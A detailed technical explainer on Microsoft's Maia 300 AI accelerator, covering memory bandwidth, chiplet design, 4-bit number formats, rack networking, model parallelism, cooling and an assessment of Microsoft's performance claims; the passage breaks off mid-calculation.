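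If language models switched to diffusion, the problem would be more serious, because Microsoft would have bought a lot of bandwidth it didn't need. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, produce a rough version of the entire output and then refine it in repeated passes. Of the trends in AI models that Ma and Patterson list, including longer contexts, reasoning and mixtures of experts, diffusion is the only one for which they consider computing power the main bottleneck. Microsoft also recognises in its August paper that diffusion requires more computing power. For now, most large language models still write one token at a time.

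### Is HBM the right way to get bandwidth?

Ma and Patterson agree that decode needs better memory more than it needs arithmetic. But they think the standard design, a very large die with fast arithmetic and many HBM stacks, suits decode poorly. Maia 300 differs from that design by using chiplets and adding relatively little arithmetic, but it depends even more on HBM than Maia 200 did.

Ma and Patterson's main objection is cost. By their figures, HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Ordinary DDR4 memory became much cheaper per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026, though they expect the prices of the two types to keep diverging in the long run. A company that wants 2.6 times the bandwidth from HBM is buying more of a component whose price has been rising.

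HBM also uses a lot of power. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivers about 41 gigabytes per second per watt, so 18 TB/s would require roughly 440 watts. That is more than half the 750-watt limit of an entire Maia 200. Peddie reports that Maia 300 gets about twice as much bandwidth per watt as its predecessor. But it has 2.6 times the bandwidth, so the power would still rise by around 30%.

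One alternative they propose is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory in the same way as HBM. A stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for the HBM4 stack in their comparison, and read at the same speed. That is just enough for the weights of a trillion-parameter model in 4 bits. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits fixed weights but not a KV cache, which grows with every token. Long conversations would still need HBM or something like it.

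Ma and Patterson also suggest stacking memory and processor vertically. Putting the arithmetic units in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would keep the same bandwidth but cut power by a factor of two to three, because the data travels a shorter distance. But a stack has less surface for cooling, so they propose running the arithmetic units slowly, since decode doesn't need them to be fast. That would take Microsoft's trade of computing power for bandwidth considerably further.

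## How is the Maia 300 chip built?

Deutscher counts seven chiplets in Maia 300's processor: four for computing, one for device control and two for moving data in and out of the package. Eight stacks of HBM4 flank the computing chiplets.

### The parts of the package

TSMC makes the computing chiplets with N2P, an enhanced version of its 2-nanometre process. In N2P transistors, the gate (the part that switches the current on and off) surrounds the channel on all sides, while in Maia 200's 3-nanometre transistors it covers only three. Surrounding the channel reduces leakage, so the circuits need less power for the same work.

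Each memory stack holds 36 gigabytes, normally in 12 layers, so the eight stacks probably contain 96 memory chips. Together the stacks supply 18 TB/s, or 2.25 TB/s each, which is about 8.8 gigabits per second on each of a stack's 2,048 data pins. If the four computing chiplets share the stacks equally, each has 72 gigabytes of nearby memory with 4.5 TB/s of bandwidth.

The device-control chiplet manages power for the other parts and collects telemetry, which is data on how the chip is running.

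Peddie describes the package differently, with the memory controllers (the circuits that send read and write requests to the HBM) and the input-output circuits on dies separate from the computing ones. Peddie gives no total and does not mention device control. The two accounts agree if Deutscher's two data-moving chiplets contain the memory controllers as well as the links to other accelerators. Microsoft may instead have put the controllers on further dies underneath the computing chiplets, where a count from above would miss them. AMD did this in its MI300 accelerator, whose base dies each contain two HBM controllers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300 Taming the Hype AI Performance*. Seven is therefore best read as a minimum, not counting the memory stacks.

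杨 (2026), in *微软推出 Maia 300 自研 AI 芯片，明年拟部署超百万颗以降低算力成本*, puts the data-moving chiplets on a 3-nanometre process, while HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott a Microsoft Maia 300 AI-gyorsítója* (2026), citing Reuters, refers only to "some" supporting dies. A smaller uncertainty therefore remains about which process the device-control chiplet uses.

HardverFokusz.hu also gives the chip's power as 950 watts and its peak speed as 13.8 petaflops in FP4. Schilling (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300*, gives the power as 1 kilowatt, probably the same figure rounded up. That peak speed is 36% higher than Maia 200's, so Peddie's 36% figure seems to describe a single chip in FP4, as assumed in the bandwidth calculations.

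| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing silicon | one die, 3 nm | four chiplets, N2P (2 nm) |
| Other chiplets | none | at least three, some on 3 nm |
| Main memory | 216 GB HBM3E, six stacks | 288 GB HBM4, eight stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 arithmetic | 10.15 petaflops | 13.8 petaflops |
| Power | 750 W | 950 W |

These figures are all specifications, not measurements. They imply that Maia 300 has twice its predecessor's memory bandwidth per watt, which agrees with Peddie. But they imply only about 7% more FP4 arithmetic per watt, a small gain for a new manufacturing process. The memory probably uses much of the power. By Ma and Patterson's estimate for HBM4, 18 TB/s would take about 440 of the 950 watts.

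### Why split a processor?

Tiny flaws occur roughly at random across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If there is one flaw per 10 square centimetres on average, a die of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance of having none (e^−0.8), and one of 2 square centimetres has an 82% chance (e^−0.2). A factory could use the same amount of silicon to make 100 of the large dies or 400 of the small ones, called chiplets. It would get about 45 working large dies, or about 327 working chiplets, enough for 81 processors with four chiplets each.

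The flaw rate in this example is an assumption. In practice the gap is smaller, because designers add spare cores to large dies and switch off the faulty ones. Assembly failures also offset part of the gain. If each part attaches successfully 99% of the time, a package with seven chiplets and eight memory stacks works 86% of the time, compared with 91% for a single die with eight stacks. A failed assembly also wastes good memory.

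Both earlier chips had nearly reached the size limit for a single die, which left Microsoft fewer options for the Maia 300's design. Four chiplets can have a much larger total area, and Microsoft can use some of it for the wider connections that eight memory stacks need.

Finally, some circuits gain little from the newest process. Input-output circuits have to drive signals along wires outside the die, and those wires don't shrink when transistors do. The circuits therefore stay almost as large on a newer process, where every square millimetre costs more. AMD's MI350 has computing dies on a 3-nanometre process and input-output dies on the much older N6, which offers good yields and low prices, according to TweakTown's *AMD details Instinct MI350*. ServeTheHome (2026) reported from Hot Chips that Meta's MTIA 400 also has separate chiplets for computing and input-output.

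Microsoft went back only one process generation, to 3 nanometres, possibly because it wanted faster or more efficient circuits than an older process could provide. Maia 200 is also a 3-nanometre chip, so Microsoft already had working network circuits for that generation and could perhaps reuse some of them.

### Near and far memory

Nvidia's Blackwell joins two very large dies with a 10 TB/s link, and software can treat the pair as a single GPU. 杨 describes Nvidia's accelerators as one giant computing die surrounded by memory, which overstates how much they differ from Maia 300.

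Sending a signal between chiplets takes more time and energy than sending it within a die, where wires are short, because the signal has to go through a transmitter, across the package and into a receiver. Links between chiplets also carry less data at once, because fewer wires fit along a chiplet's edge than inside it.

A good link within a package uses roughly half a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit. If software spread data evenly over Maia 300's memory, only a quarter of the data each computing chiplet needed would be in its own memory stacks. At full speed, moving the other three quarters between chiplets would use about 54 watts, or nearly 6% of the chip's power, even if each bit crossed only one extra link.

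Engineers call this arrangement non-uniform memory because every chiplet can use all of the memory but reaches the nearest part faster. Servers with two processors have worked this way for decades. Maia 200 had uniform memory, so the change creates new work for Microsoft's programmers. AMD tries to spare its customers that work with a link in the MI350 that, according to TweakTown, gives every chiplet full bandwidth to a single, flat memory space.

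Where software stores the example model's 40 billion weights can affect how long they take to read. Software can give each computing chiplet a quarter of every weight matrix and store that quarter in the two nearest stacks. Each of the four chiplets then reads its 5 gigabytes at 4.5 TB/s, which takes 1.1 milliseconds. If the software scatters the weights over all eight stacks instead, each chiplet has to fetch 3.75 of its 5 gigabytes from the other six stacks. If the links can deliver 2 TB/s to each chiplet, a figure chosen only for illustration, reading the weights takes 1.9 milliseconds, about 70% longer, even though the memory is just as fast.

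Weights are fairly easy to place because they stay fixed and a dense model uses them in the same order every time. The chiplets still have to exchange activations, but for one token these are only a few kilobytes per layer. The KV cache also divides evenly in this example because the model has eight sets of keys and values in each layer, and each chiplet can keep two.

A mixture-of-experts model is harder to place across the four chiplets because its experts are selected at run time. If software stores each expert next to one chiplet, a heavily used expert can overload that chiplet while the other three wait. Splitting every expert across all four chiplets evens out the work but leaves each chiplet with smaller matrices, and Maia 200 used its memory bandwidth poorly on small matrices.

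### Software that directs the data

Maia 300 keeps Maia 200's approach, in which software plans where data sits and when it moves. According to Peddie, the software also handles synchronisation and conversion between number formats.

ServeTheHome's report on Maia 200 gives an example of such a plan for a batch of matrix multiplications. The chip gathers the inputs over its central network, loads the weights from HBM and keeps the output in the SRAM of the tile computing it. Each number in the output is a sum of thousands of products, and the tile adds to that sum at every step, so sending partial sums to HBM and back would be much slower. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026) lists Maia 200's SRAM bandwidth as 80 TB/s, more than 11 times its HBM bandwidth.

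The plan also has to allow for the delay before data arrives. If HBM takes a microsecond to deliver requested data, the software must always have at least 18 megabytes requested but not yet received to keep the memory fully busy at 18 TB/s. It must also reserve SRAM for that data. With the same delay, Maia 200 needs only 7 megabytes because its memory is slower.

For each operation, the compiler or the programmer has to cut the matrices into blocks that fit in SRAM, assign the blocks to chiplets and tiles, schedule the copies, and add the semaphores that make one engine wait for another. Mistakes can be hard to find. If a semaphore is missing, a matrix unit may start on a block before the copy has finished, and the chip will produce wrong numbers without stopping.

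Variable workloads are another difficulty. A compiler can plan best when it knows the size of every matrix in advance, but prompt lengths and the number of users change. Developers often prepare versions of a kernel for several sizes and fill the unused space with padding. If the smallest version that fits a 1,100-token prompt is built for 2,048 tokens, 46% of the work is spent on padding. Preparing more versions reduces the waste but means more kernels to compile and test.

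Most developers would not write these plans themselves. Microsoft's software kit for Maia 200 works with PyTorch, the framework researchers use for most AI models, and includes the Triton compiler and a library of ready-made kernels. Even so, NAND Research expects customers to spend considerable effort checking performance and arranging data for the chip's SRAM, and perhaps restructuring the software that serves their models. On Maia 300 they would also have to consider which HBM stack to use. A kernel written as if all memory were equal might still run, but more slowly than one would expect from the specifications.

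Microsoft can accept this more easily than a company that sells chips could. Its engineers can tune the kernels for a popular model once, then use them to serve an enormous number of requests. A customer with an unusual model and modest traffic would gain much less from the same effort.

### Four-bit numbers in blocks

The 16 codes in MXFP4 represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 0.5, so without a scale factor nearly all of them would round to zero.

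The scale is always a power of two. To find it, software takes the largest number in the block, ignoring minus signs, rounds it down to a power of two and divides by four. Suppose the table shows eight of a block's 32 weights, and 0.180 is the largest of all 32. Rounding 0.180 down gives 1/8, so the scale is 1/32. The software divides each weight by 1/32 and stores the nearest available value. The chip multiplies the stored value by 1/32 to recover the approximate weight.

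| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored value | Weight read back | Read back if the block also contains 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.031 | 0 |
| −0.118 | −3.78 | −4 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.007 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.052 | 1.66 | 1.5 | 0.047 | 0 |
| −0.083 | −2.66 | −3 | −0.094 | −0.125 |
| 0.180 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| −0.016 | −0.51 | −0.5 | −0.016 | 0 |
| 0.099 | 3.17 | 3 | 0.094 | 0.125 |

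Seven of the eight weights are restored to within about 13% of their original values, and the smallest becomes zero. To multiply two blocks, the chip multiplies the short numbers, adds the 32 products and applies both scales once at the end. Because the scales are powers of two, this step only changes an exponent.

The main risk is outliers, as the final column shows. A single weight of 1.5 elsewhere in the block raises the scale to 1/4, which turns four of the eight weights into zero and leaves the other four the same size. Language models produce such outliers, especially in their activations, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

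Engineers can keep the most sensitive layers in 8 bits, or transform the numbers before rounding so that outliers are spread over many values. They can also train the model with 4-bit rounding in place, so that it adapts. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, which store most of their weights in MXFP4. That is encouraging for Microsoft, since Maia runs OpenAI models, but a model trained without 4-bit rounding may lose more accuracy. A small loss may not matter in a summary, but it matters more in code because a single wrong token can break a program.

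Peddie calls Maia 300's version of MXFP4 "enhanced" without explaining how. Microsoft could have made changes similar to those in Nvidia's rival format, NVFP4. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers, so an outlier affects fewer neighbours, and its scales are not limited to powers of two. But it needs an average of 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for standard MXFP4.

### Storing numbers in less than 3 bits

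Maia 300's storage formats below 3 bits save even more memory. For example, a format with 2-bit codes and one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers would average 2.25 bits per number. The example model's weights would shrink from 21 gigabytes in MXFP4 to 11, and reading them would take 0.6 milliseconds instead of 1.2.

A smaller model helps in decode because the arithmetic units are usually idle until data arrives from memory. The arithmetic itself runs no faster, since the chip converts the numbers back to a longer format before multiplying them. This conversion needs to happen in hardware to work well. Otherwise the vector units would have to unpack billions of numbers in every round, which could cancel out the time saved on reading.

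2-bit formats carry a much greater accuracy risk than MXFP4 because a 2-bit code has only four possible values. They may suit some weights or parts of the KV cache better than a whole model. Microsoft's engineers would have to find out which parts of each model can tolerate them.

### Faster softmax

The chip's vector units have new instructions for softmax. Suppose the model scores three earlier tokens 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by the total, so the tokens get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight.

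A processor takes much longer to calculate a power of e than to multiply two numbers, and attention requires many powers of e. If the example model has 40 attention heads in each of its 64 layers, it must calculate about 51 million of them for every new token of a reply about the 20,000-token contract.

When each key and value has 128 numbers, the matrix units do 512 operations for every power of e the vector units calculate. To keep the matrix units busy at 13.8 petaflops, the vector units would have to calculate 27 trillion powers a second, or half as many if attention runs in 8-bit numbers at half the speed. Maia 200's best attention result, 1.65 petaflops, corresponds to about 3 trillion powers a second for heads of this size. Faster softmax should therefore help most in prefill, when arithmetic is the limit.

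Peddie also mentions instructions for casting numbers to low precision. After attention, the chip may have to convert the results back into 4-bit or 8-bit blocks by finding the largest number in each block, choosing a scale and rounding everything else. Software can convert weights in advance, but not activations, which are new every time.

### What fits in 288 gigabytes

A model with 500 billion parameters (weights) takes up 250 gigabytes at 4 bits each, or 266 gigabytes with MXFP4's shared scales. It fits in Maia 300's 288 gigabytes of memory but not in Maia 200's 216. With the scales included, the largest model that fits on one chip has about 407 billion parameters on Maia 200 and 542 billion on Maia 300. At 2.25 bits each, a trillion parameters would fit on Maia 300 with 7 gigabytes to spare.

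A chip that can hold a whole model may still have too little memory left to serve many people. The 500-billion-parameter model leaves only 22 gigabytes for KV caches. Even if its cache were as small as the example model's, at 2.6 gigabytes per contract, that would be enough for only eight users. Two Maia 300s sharing one copy of the model would have 310 gigabytes left, enough for 118 users.

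## How do thousands of Maia 300 chips work as one machine?

Chips can share a model like this only if they exchange data quickly. Microsoft groups Maia 300s into trays, racks and superpods, and connects the chips differently at each level.

### From tray to superpod

A tray is a flat drawer of electronics that slides into a rack. Peddie reports that each Maia 300 tray holds four accelerators with their own host processor, memory, storage and cooling. The host is an ordinary server processor that starts the accelerators and passes requests to them. Every tray has one, so the rack needs no separate host trays.

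A full rack holds 24 of these trays, or 96 accelerators, plus three liquid-cooled switch trays containing six switch chips. A switch reads the address on each packet of data and forwards it, so any accelerator can reach any other without a direct wire between them. Within a tray, direct links join the accelerators in pairs. All other traffic in the rack goes through the switches over electrical links.

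A superpod joins up to 128 racks through a second tier of switches. Optical links between the racks provide up to 750 GB/s per chip. The largest Maia 200 cluster also has 128 racks, according to ServeTheHome, so Maia 300 goes from 6,144 chips to 12,288 by fitting twice as many into each rack.

Distance explains the change from copper to fibre. A tutorial at Hot Chips (2025) advised engineers to use copper wherever possible, because optical links need extra parts to turn electrical signals into light and back. But a fast signal keeps only 5 to 18% of its power after a metre of copper cable, compared with half after a kilometre of fibre, according to another part of the tutorial.

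| | Tray | Rack | Superpod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4 | 96 | 12,288 |
| Main memory | 1.2 terabytes | 27.6 terabytes | 3.5 petabytes |
| Peak FP4 arithmetic | 55 petaflops | 1,325 petaflops | 170,000 petaflops |
| Maximum power | about 7 kW, with its share of the switches | 167 kW | about 21 MW |

Multiplying the rack's power by 128 gives 21.4 megawatts for the superpod. That excludes the building's cooling, and the second-tier switches if they sit outside the racks. One gigawatt would run about 47 superpods.

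At 950 watts each, the 96 accelerators use 91 kilowatts of the rack's 167-kilowatt maximum, leaving 76 kilowatts, or 45%, for everything else. If each chip uses the full kilowatt that Schilling gives, 71 kilowatts remain. Host processors, switches and pumps use some of the remainder, some is lost in the power supplies, and the maximum may include some headroom. Comparing Maia 300 with a rival on chip power alone therefore leaves out almost half of the rack's maximum power.

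Few jobs would use a whole superpod at once. In MXFP4, a model with a trillion parameters takes 531 gigabytes, so two chips can hold it. A superpod is more like a pool of chips that software can divide into groups of the size each model needs.

### One network instead of two

Google's Ironwood chips have the usual two networks. In its Hot Chips presentation, Google showed its own inter-chip links connecting chips within a superpod (scale-up) and network cards connecting one superpod to another (scale-out).

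With two networks, the operator has to buy and power two sets of equipment. Each network's capacity is also fixed, so a job that sends a lot of data between groups can't use idle links within them. Deutscher adds that chips typically need the host's processor or a separate network card to switch from one kind of communication to the other.

Like its predecessors, Maia 300 uses one Ethernet-based network for both kinds of traffic, so it needs no scale-out card. Microsoft said in its August paper that Maia 200's network accounts for less than 20% of the system's cost. Dighe and Levin argued in January that inference doesn't need the heavy all-to-all communication of training, so a cheaper network is enough.

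The August paper also explains how Maia 200 chips exchange data without a host processor. When the receiving chip has space ready, it sends the other chip a memory address. The sender splits its data into packets, spreads them over several paths and writes them directly into the receiver's SRAM or HBM. Both chips record which packets have arrived, so the packets can arrive in any order and the sender resends only the missing ones. The procedure is the same whether the receiver is in the next tray or another rack. Maia 300 also has a custom Ethernet protocol, which probably works in a similar way.

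A more important change is how the bandwidth is divided. Each Maia 200 has 28 network links of 50 GB/s. Twenty run directly to the other three chips in the tray, so 1,000 of the chip's 1,400 GB/s cannot carry data straight to another rack. The other eight go to switches, which have three times as much capacity to the chips as to other racks. If every chip sends data out of the rack at once, each gets about 133 GB/s.

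Deutscher reports that Maia 300's network can shift bandwidth between traffic inside the rack and traffic between racks to suit each job. This flexibility may be why Microsoft gave up direct links between all four chips in a tray. Direct links are fast, but their bandwidth can't be redirected to other chips the way a switched link's can.

It is unclear whether the 750 GB/s between racks counts one direction or adds both. Microsoft added the two directions to get the 2.8 TB/s it advertised at Maia 200's launch, so the calculations here assume 375 GB/s each way. That would still be 2.8 times what Maia 200 offers when all its chips send at once.

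On a shared network, a large transfer can hold up a small but urgent one. Maia 200 therefore gives some traffic priority, both on the network and inside the chip. In Microsoft's tests, eight Maia 200 chips gathering data from one another reached 94% of the highest possible bandwidth for large transfers, and 78% of the limit for small ones, where delay matters most. These are good results, but tests on eight chips in two trays don't show how well the network performs when thousands of chips use it at once.

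### How software spreads a model over the chips

Engineers have three main ways to divide a model, and they often combine them.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies by its slice of each weight matrix, and the chips must add up their partial results before any of them can continue. They normally do this twice per layer, once after attention and once after the block that follows it. The 40-billion-weight example model has 64 layers, so its chips exchange results 128 times for each token.

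Splitting the model across chips can make replies faster, because each chip has less to read. One Maia 300 takes 1.1 milliseconds to read the whole model, while four take 0.28 milliseconds to read a quarter each. But the chips also have to exchange data, and Microsoft estimates that a small message takes up to about 4 microseconds to cross Maia 200's switches. At 4 microseconds each, 128 exchanges add 0.51 milliseconds, bringing the total to 0.79 milliseconds. If each exchange took 10 microseconds because it had to reach another rack, the total would be 1.56 milliseconds, which is slower than using one chip.

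Long conversations benefit more because the chips can also divide the KV cache. With 50 users and their 20,000-token contracts, four chips would finish a round of decode in less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 8.4 milliseconds for one chip.

Prefill needs high bandwidth between chips as well as fast arithmetic. To process one contract, each of the four chips must send about 39 gigabytes of partial results. That would take 105 milliseconds at 375 GB/s, while the arithmetic takes only 29 milliseconds. Peddie reports that Microsoft keeps tensor parallelism inside a rack, which makes sense given these figures.

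Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. One rack could hold layers 1 to 16 of the example model, the next layers 17 to 32, and so on. A token's data then crosses between racks only three times, with about 10 kilobytes sent each time, so even a fairly slow link is fast enough. The method allows very large models but doesn't make an individual reply faster, because the token still has to pass through every layer in order. The four racks also need several batches in progress at once, or three will be idle while the other works.

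Expert parallelism places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each layer sends a token's data only to the chips with the experts it needs, then collects the results. If Microsoft put each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 selectable experts on its own chip, they would fill more than two and a half racks. Spreading experts across more chips also helps give each expert a large enough batch.

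Mixture-of-experts models create a lot of traffic between chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. If the chips send these numbers out in 8 bits and return the results in 16, each token generates about 10 megabytes of traffic. For a chip handling 100 users, sending all of it between racks would take 2.7 milliseconds per round at 375 GB/s, and 7.5 milliseconds at the 133 GB/s available on a busy Maia 200 network. That difference is significant when the target is 20 to 30 milliseconds per token, so the extra bandwidth between racks probably matters most for these models. Software can hide some of the delay by processing half of the batch while the other half's data is on the network.

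Peddie reports that expert and pipeline parallelism can both span racks on Maia 300. A very large model might combine them with tensor parallelism inside each rack.

### Why do prefill and decode run on different chips?

Suppose one chip handles both phases and is writing replies for 50 people when somebody submits a 20,000-token contract. Prefill takes at least 116 milliseconds, and if the chip does it all in one go, the 50 replies stop for that long. That is far longer than the 20 to 30 milliseconds per token that Microsoft aims for, so the 50 people would notice the text stuttering. The person with the contract can wait a little, since the August paper allows 300 to 4,000 milliseconds for the first token.

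Microsoft researchers worked on this problem well before Maia 300. In *Splitwise*, first posted in 2023, Patel, Choukse and colleagues proposed running the two phases, prefill and decode, on separate machines. *Inference without Interference* (2024), which cites *Splitwise*, also proposed a separate group for each phase. The "interference" in its title refers to one phase disrupting the other.

The two phases can also share a chip. *Splitwiser* (Aali, Cardoza and Capo, 2025) ran them side by side on a single GPU to avoid sending data between devices and to use arithmetic units that decode leaves idle, though its results were preliminary. A common alternative is to cut a long prompt into chunks and process one between rounds of decode. A 512-token chunk takes the example model about 3 milliseconds on a Maia 300, a delay few users would notice. For a small service, either method may be better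 than reserving chips for each phase.

The case for separation depends on how quickly the KV cache can move. On Maia 300, a request goes through these steps:

1. A scheduler sends the prompt to a prefill group, which processes it and builds the cache.
2. The prefill group sends the cache to a decode group over the same Ethernet network that carries everything else.
3. The decode group adds the user to its batch and writes the reply.
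4. The prefill group deletes its copy and starts on another prompt.

The contract's cache is 2.6 gigabytes. Sending it takes 7 milliseconds at 375 GB/s, compared with 52 milliseconds over a typical 400-gigabit network card. The prefill chips can also send the cache for the first layers while they are still working on later ones, so most of the transfer adds no delay. A chip that only processes contracts like this one produces about 23 gigabytes of cache per second, or 6% of what it could send. The transfer takes little time or bandwidth on Maia 300, as long as the network isn't congested.

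The size of each group depends on the service. The table shows the example model running on a rack of 96 chips, each holding a full copy. Decode time is each user's share of the time a batch takes, with 100 users per batch for documents and 200 for chat.

| | Document service | Chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 20,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Reply | 200 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Prefill time per request | 116 ms | 2.9 ms |
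| Decode time per request | 31 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Chips for prefill | 75 | 33 |
| Chips for decode | 21 | 63 |

A fixed split would waste much of the rack. If the operator divided the rack for chat and then used it for documents, the 33 prefill chips would limit the whole service to less than half the requests it could handle with 75.

These times assume peak speed. If decode used only half of the memory bandwidth, as Maia 200 did with small matrices, the document service would need 34 decode chips instead of 21. Operators would have to measure the real ratio and adjust it as demand changes. Adjusting it is easier when both groups use the same chip, because software can move chips between them. But the prefill chips then have expensive memory bandwidth that they rarely need.

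### Removing the heat

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat. Peddie reports that liquid removes more than 80% of the heat in a Maia 300 rack and that air cools the memory and storage. This memory is presumably the host's, since the HBM is in the same package as the processor.

At full power, the liquid has to remove at least 134 kilowatts of heat. If the coolant is mostly water and warms by 10 degrees, that takes about 3 litres per second. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow through the rack at about 11 cubic metres per second, which is hardly practical. Air still has to remove the remaining heat, up to 33 kilowatts, which is a lot for one rack.

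Operators can connect the racks to a building's cooling water supply if it has one. In older, air-cooled buildings, they can add a heat exchanger, much like the "sidekick" beside Maia 100 racks, with fans that transfer heat from the liquid to the room's air. Meta does the same with its Catalina racks, according to a talk at Hot Chips, and has leak sensors on key components and at tray, rack and floor level. The response to a leak depends on its location and severity.

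The heat exchanger lets Microsoft use existing buildings, but the air conditioning still has to remove all 167 kilowatts of heat per rack, or 21 megawatts for a superpod. Many older data centres would have to leave space empty between racks or install only part of a superpod.

### What happens when a chip fails?

A superpod has 12,288 accelerators, so failures are routine. If 5% of them failed each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would lose about 12 a week. Each failure also stops the other chips in the same tensor-parallel group, because each chip holds only a slice of every layer.

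Microsoft prepares for chip failures by keeping hot spares, chips that are already running and ready to take over. Peddie reports that schedulers can use spare capacity in another rack of the superpod without changing the kernels. This is a benefit of the single network, because every rack has the same kind of chip and the same kind of connection.

A tensor-parallel group has to stay inside a rack, so a spare in another rack can't replace just one of its chips. The scheduler would probably have to move the whole group. For a trillion-parameter model on eight chips, each replacement needs about 66 gigabytes of weights. Copying them from a working group at 375 GB/s would take about 0.2 seconds, but loading them from storage would take much longer. The KV caches on the failed chip are lost unless the system has kept copies, so users in the middle of a reply would have to wait for prefill to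 run again.

Switches fail too. Each Maia 200 connects to four separate sets of switches, so if one switch fails, the chip loses only a quarter of its switched bandwidth. Maia 300 has six switch chips per rack, and if every accelerator connects to all of them, a chip would lose only a sixth.

Spare chips cost money and use some power even when idle. Keeping one rack of 128 in reserve would take less than 1% of a superpod's capacity. A smaller cluster would have to reserve a larger share for the same protection, such as 12.5% if it had eight racks.

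## How far can Microsoft's performance figures be trusted?

Microsoft builds its racks to produce tokens cheaply, and in October it made four claims about this, three for Maia 300 and one for Maia 200. Most of the wording in the table comes from The Bubble's *Microsoft plans to scale Azure Maia to multi-gigawatt systems by 2027* (2026), which paraphrases Microsoft's announcement. Peddie is the source for performance per watt, and Chiappetta's *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (2026) is the source for the Maia 200 line.

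| Chip | Claim | Compared with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 300 | "up to seven times the rack-scale token throughput" | a Maia 200 rack | expected |
| Maia 300 | "more than 2.5 times the performance per watt" | a Maia 200 rack | stated before production |
| Maia 300 | "40% more tokens per megawatt" | "leading GPU-based systems", unnamed | projected |
| Maia 200 | "1.7x higher token throughput per watt" in Teams, Copilot and Cowork | "leading GPUs", unnamed | stated for a chip in use |

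The launch coverage doesn't specify the model, prompt length or response speed for any of Microsoft's performance figures. The three Maia 300 figures must be forecasts, at least in part, because production racks will not exist until 2027. Engineers can make such forecasts from simulations and prototype chips, and the forecasts may prove accurate.

Only the Maia 200 figure could come from a working data centre, but Microsoft may have measured it in a separate test instead. Chiappetta describes the chip's Copilot work as "limited", so even a figure from live traffic might cover only some of Copilot's features.

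Some readers probably thought the 1.7-times gain reported for Maia 200 applied to Maia 300. The full headline of *Microsoft unveils Maia 300, its most powerful AI chip yet* (Moore, 2026) suggests that the new chip might improve Teams, Copilot and Cowork, which it may well do one day. The wording of the Maia 200 claim has also softened since October. When Microsoft announced volume production of that chip in November, 观点新媒体's *微软自研AI加速器Maia200投入规模化生产 每瓦token处理量最高提升1.7倍* (2026) gave the gain as "up to" 1.7 times, with no baseline.

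### Seven times the tokens per rack

A Maia 300 rack has 96 chips and a Maia 200 rack has 48, so seven times the output per rack means 3.5 times the output per chip. Peddie reaches the same figure and attributes much of the gain to memory bandwidth, which is 2.57 times as high per chip. That leaves a factor of 1.36 (3.5 divided by 2.57) unexplained.

Peak FP4 arithmetic also rose by 36%, but the two gains don't multiply. Faster memory speeds up only the work limited by memory speed, and faster arithmetic speeds up only the rest, so a whole job becomes between 1.36 and 2.57 times as fast. The request about the 20,000-token contract, for example, was 2.2 times as fast.

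On these two specifications alone, then, a full rack should produce about 5.1 times as many tokens in decode and process prompts about 2.7 times as fast. Getting to seven requires something else, and there are several candidates:

- **Shorter numbers.** Maia 300 can store data in less than 3 bits per number. If the average fell from MXFP4's 4.25 bits to about 3.1, the chip would read 1.36 times as many numbers per second. Roughly 57% of the data would have to be in a 2.25-bit format, which could make the answers less accurate.
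- **Better use of the memory.** The 5.1-fold estimate assumes that both chips use the same share of their peak bandwidth. If a full model used, say, 55% on Maia 200 and 75% on Maia 300, that would also supply the missing factor. The new instructions for softmax and for converting number formats could help, because the chip would spend less time on work between memory reads.
- **A faster network.** Each chip can probably send about 2.8 times as much data between racks as before. This helps mixture-of-experts models, but a gain of 2.8 can't by itself lift the total to 3.5.
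- **A strict limit on response time.** This can produce a large ratio without any other improvement.

Suppose a service has to generate a new token for each user every 10 milliseconds, and each user is asking about a 20,000-token contract. Maia 200 can read 70 gigabytes in that time. The example model's weights take up 20 gigabytes, leaving 50 for KV caches, enough for 19 users. Maia 300 can read 180 gigabytes, which leaves 160 for KV caches, enough for 61 users. That is 3.2 times as many users with only 2.57 times the bandwidth, because both chips have to read the same 20 gigabytes of weights.

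The ratio grows as the limit gets stricter. At 8 milliseconds per token, Maia 300 can serve 47 users and Maia 200 can serve 13, a ratio of 3.6. At 3 milliseconds, Maia 300 can serve 12 and Maia 200 can't serve any, so the ratio is infinite. In practice, an operator would split the model over several Maia 200 chips before reaching that point, which would reduce the difference. Still, a claim of "up to" seven times means little, because some combination of model and response time will almost always give that ratio. The useful measure is how much a rack gains on the services that Microsoft actually runs.

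The missing factor is also larger than 1.36 if Microsoft's comparison covered whole requests. Faster memory and arithmetic improved the contract request by a factor of 2.2, so the other improvements would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.6.

### Does the performance per watt fit?

If a Maia 300 rack produces seven times the tokens at 2.5 times the performance per watt, it must draw 2.8 times the power of a Maia 200 rack:

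7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8

167 kW ÷ 2.8 = about 60 kW

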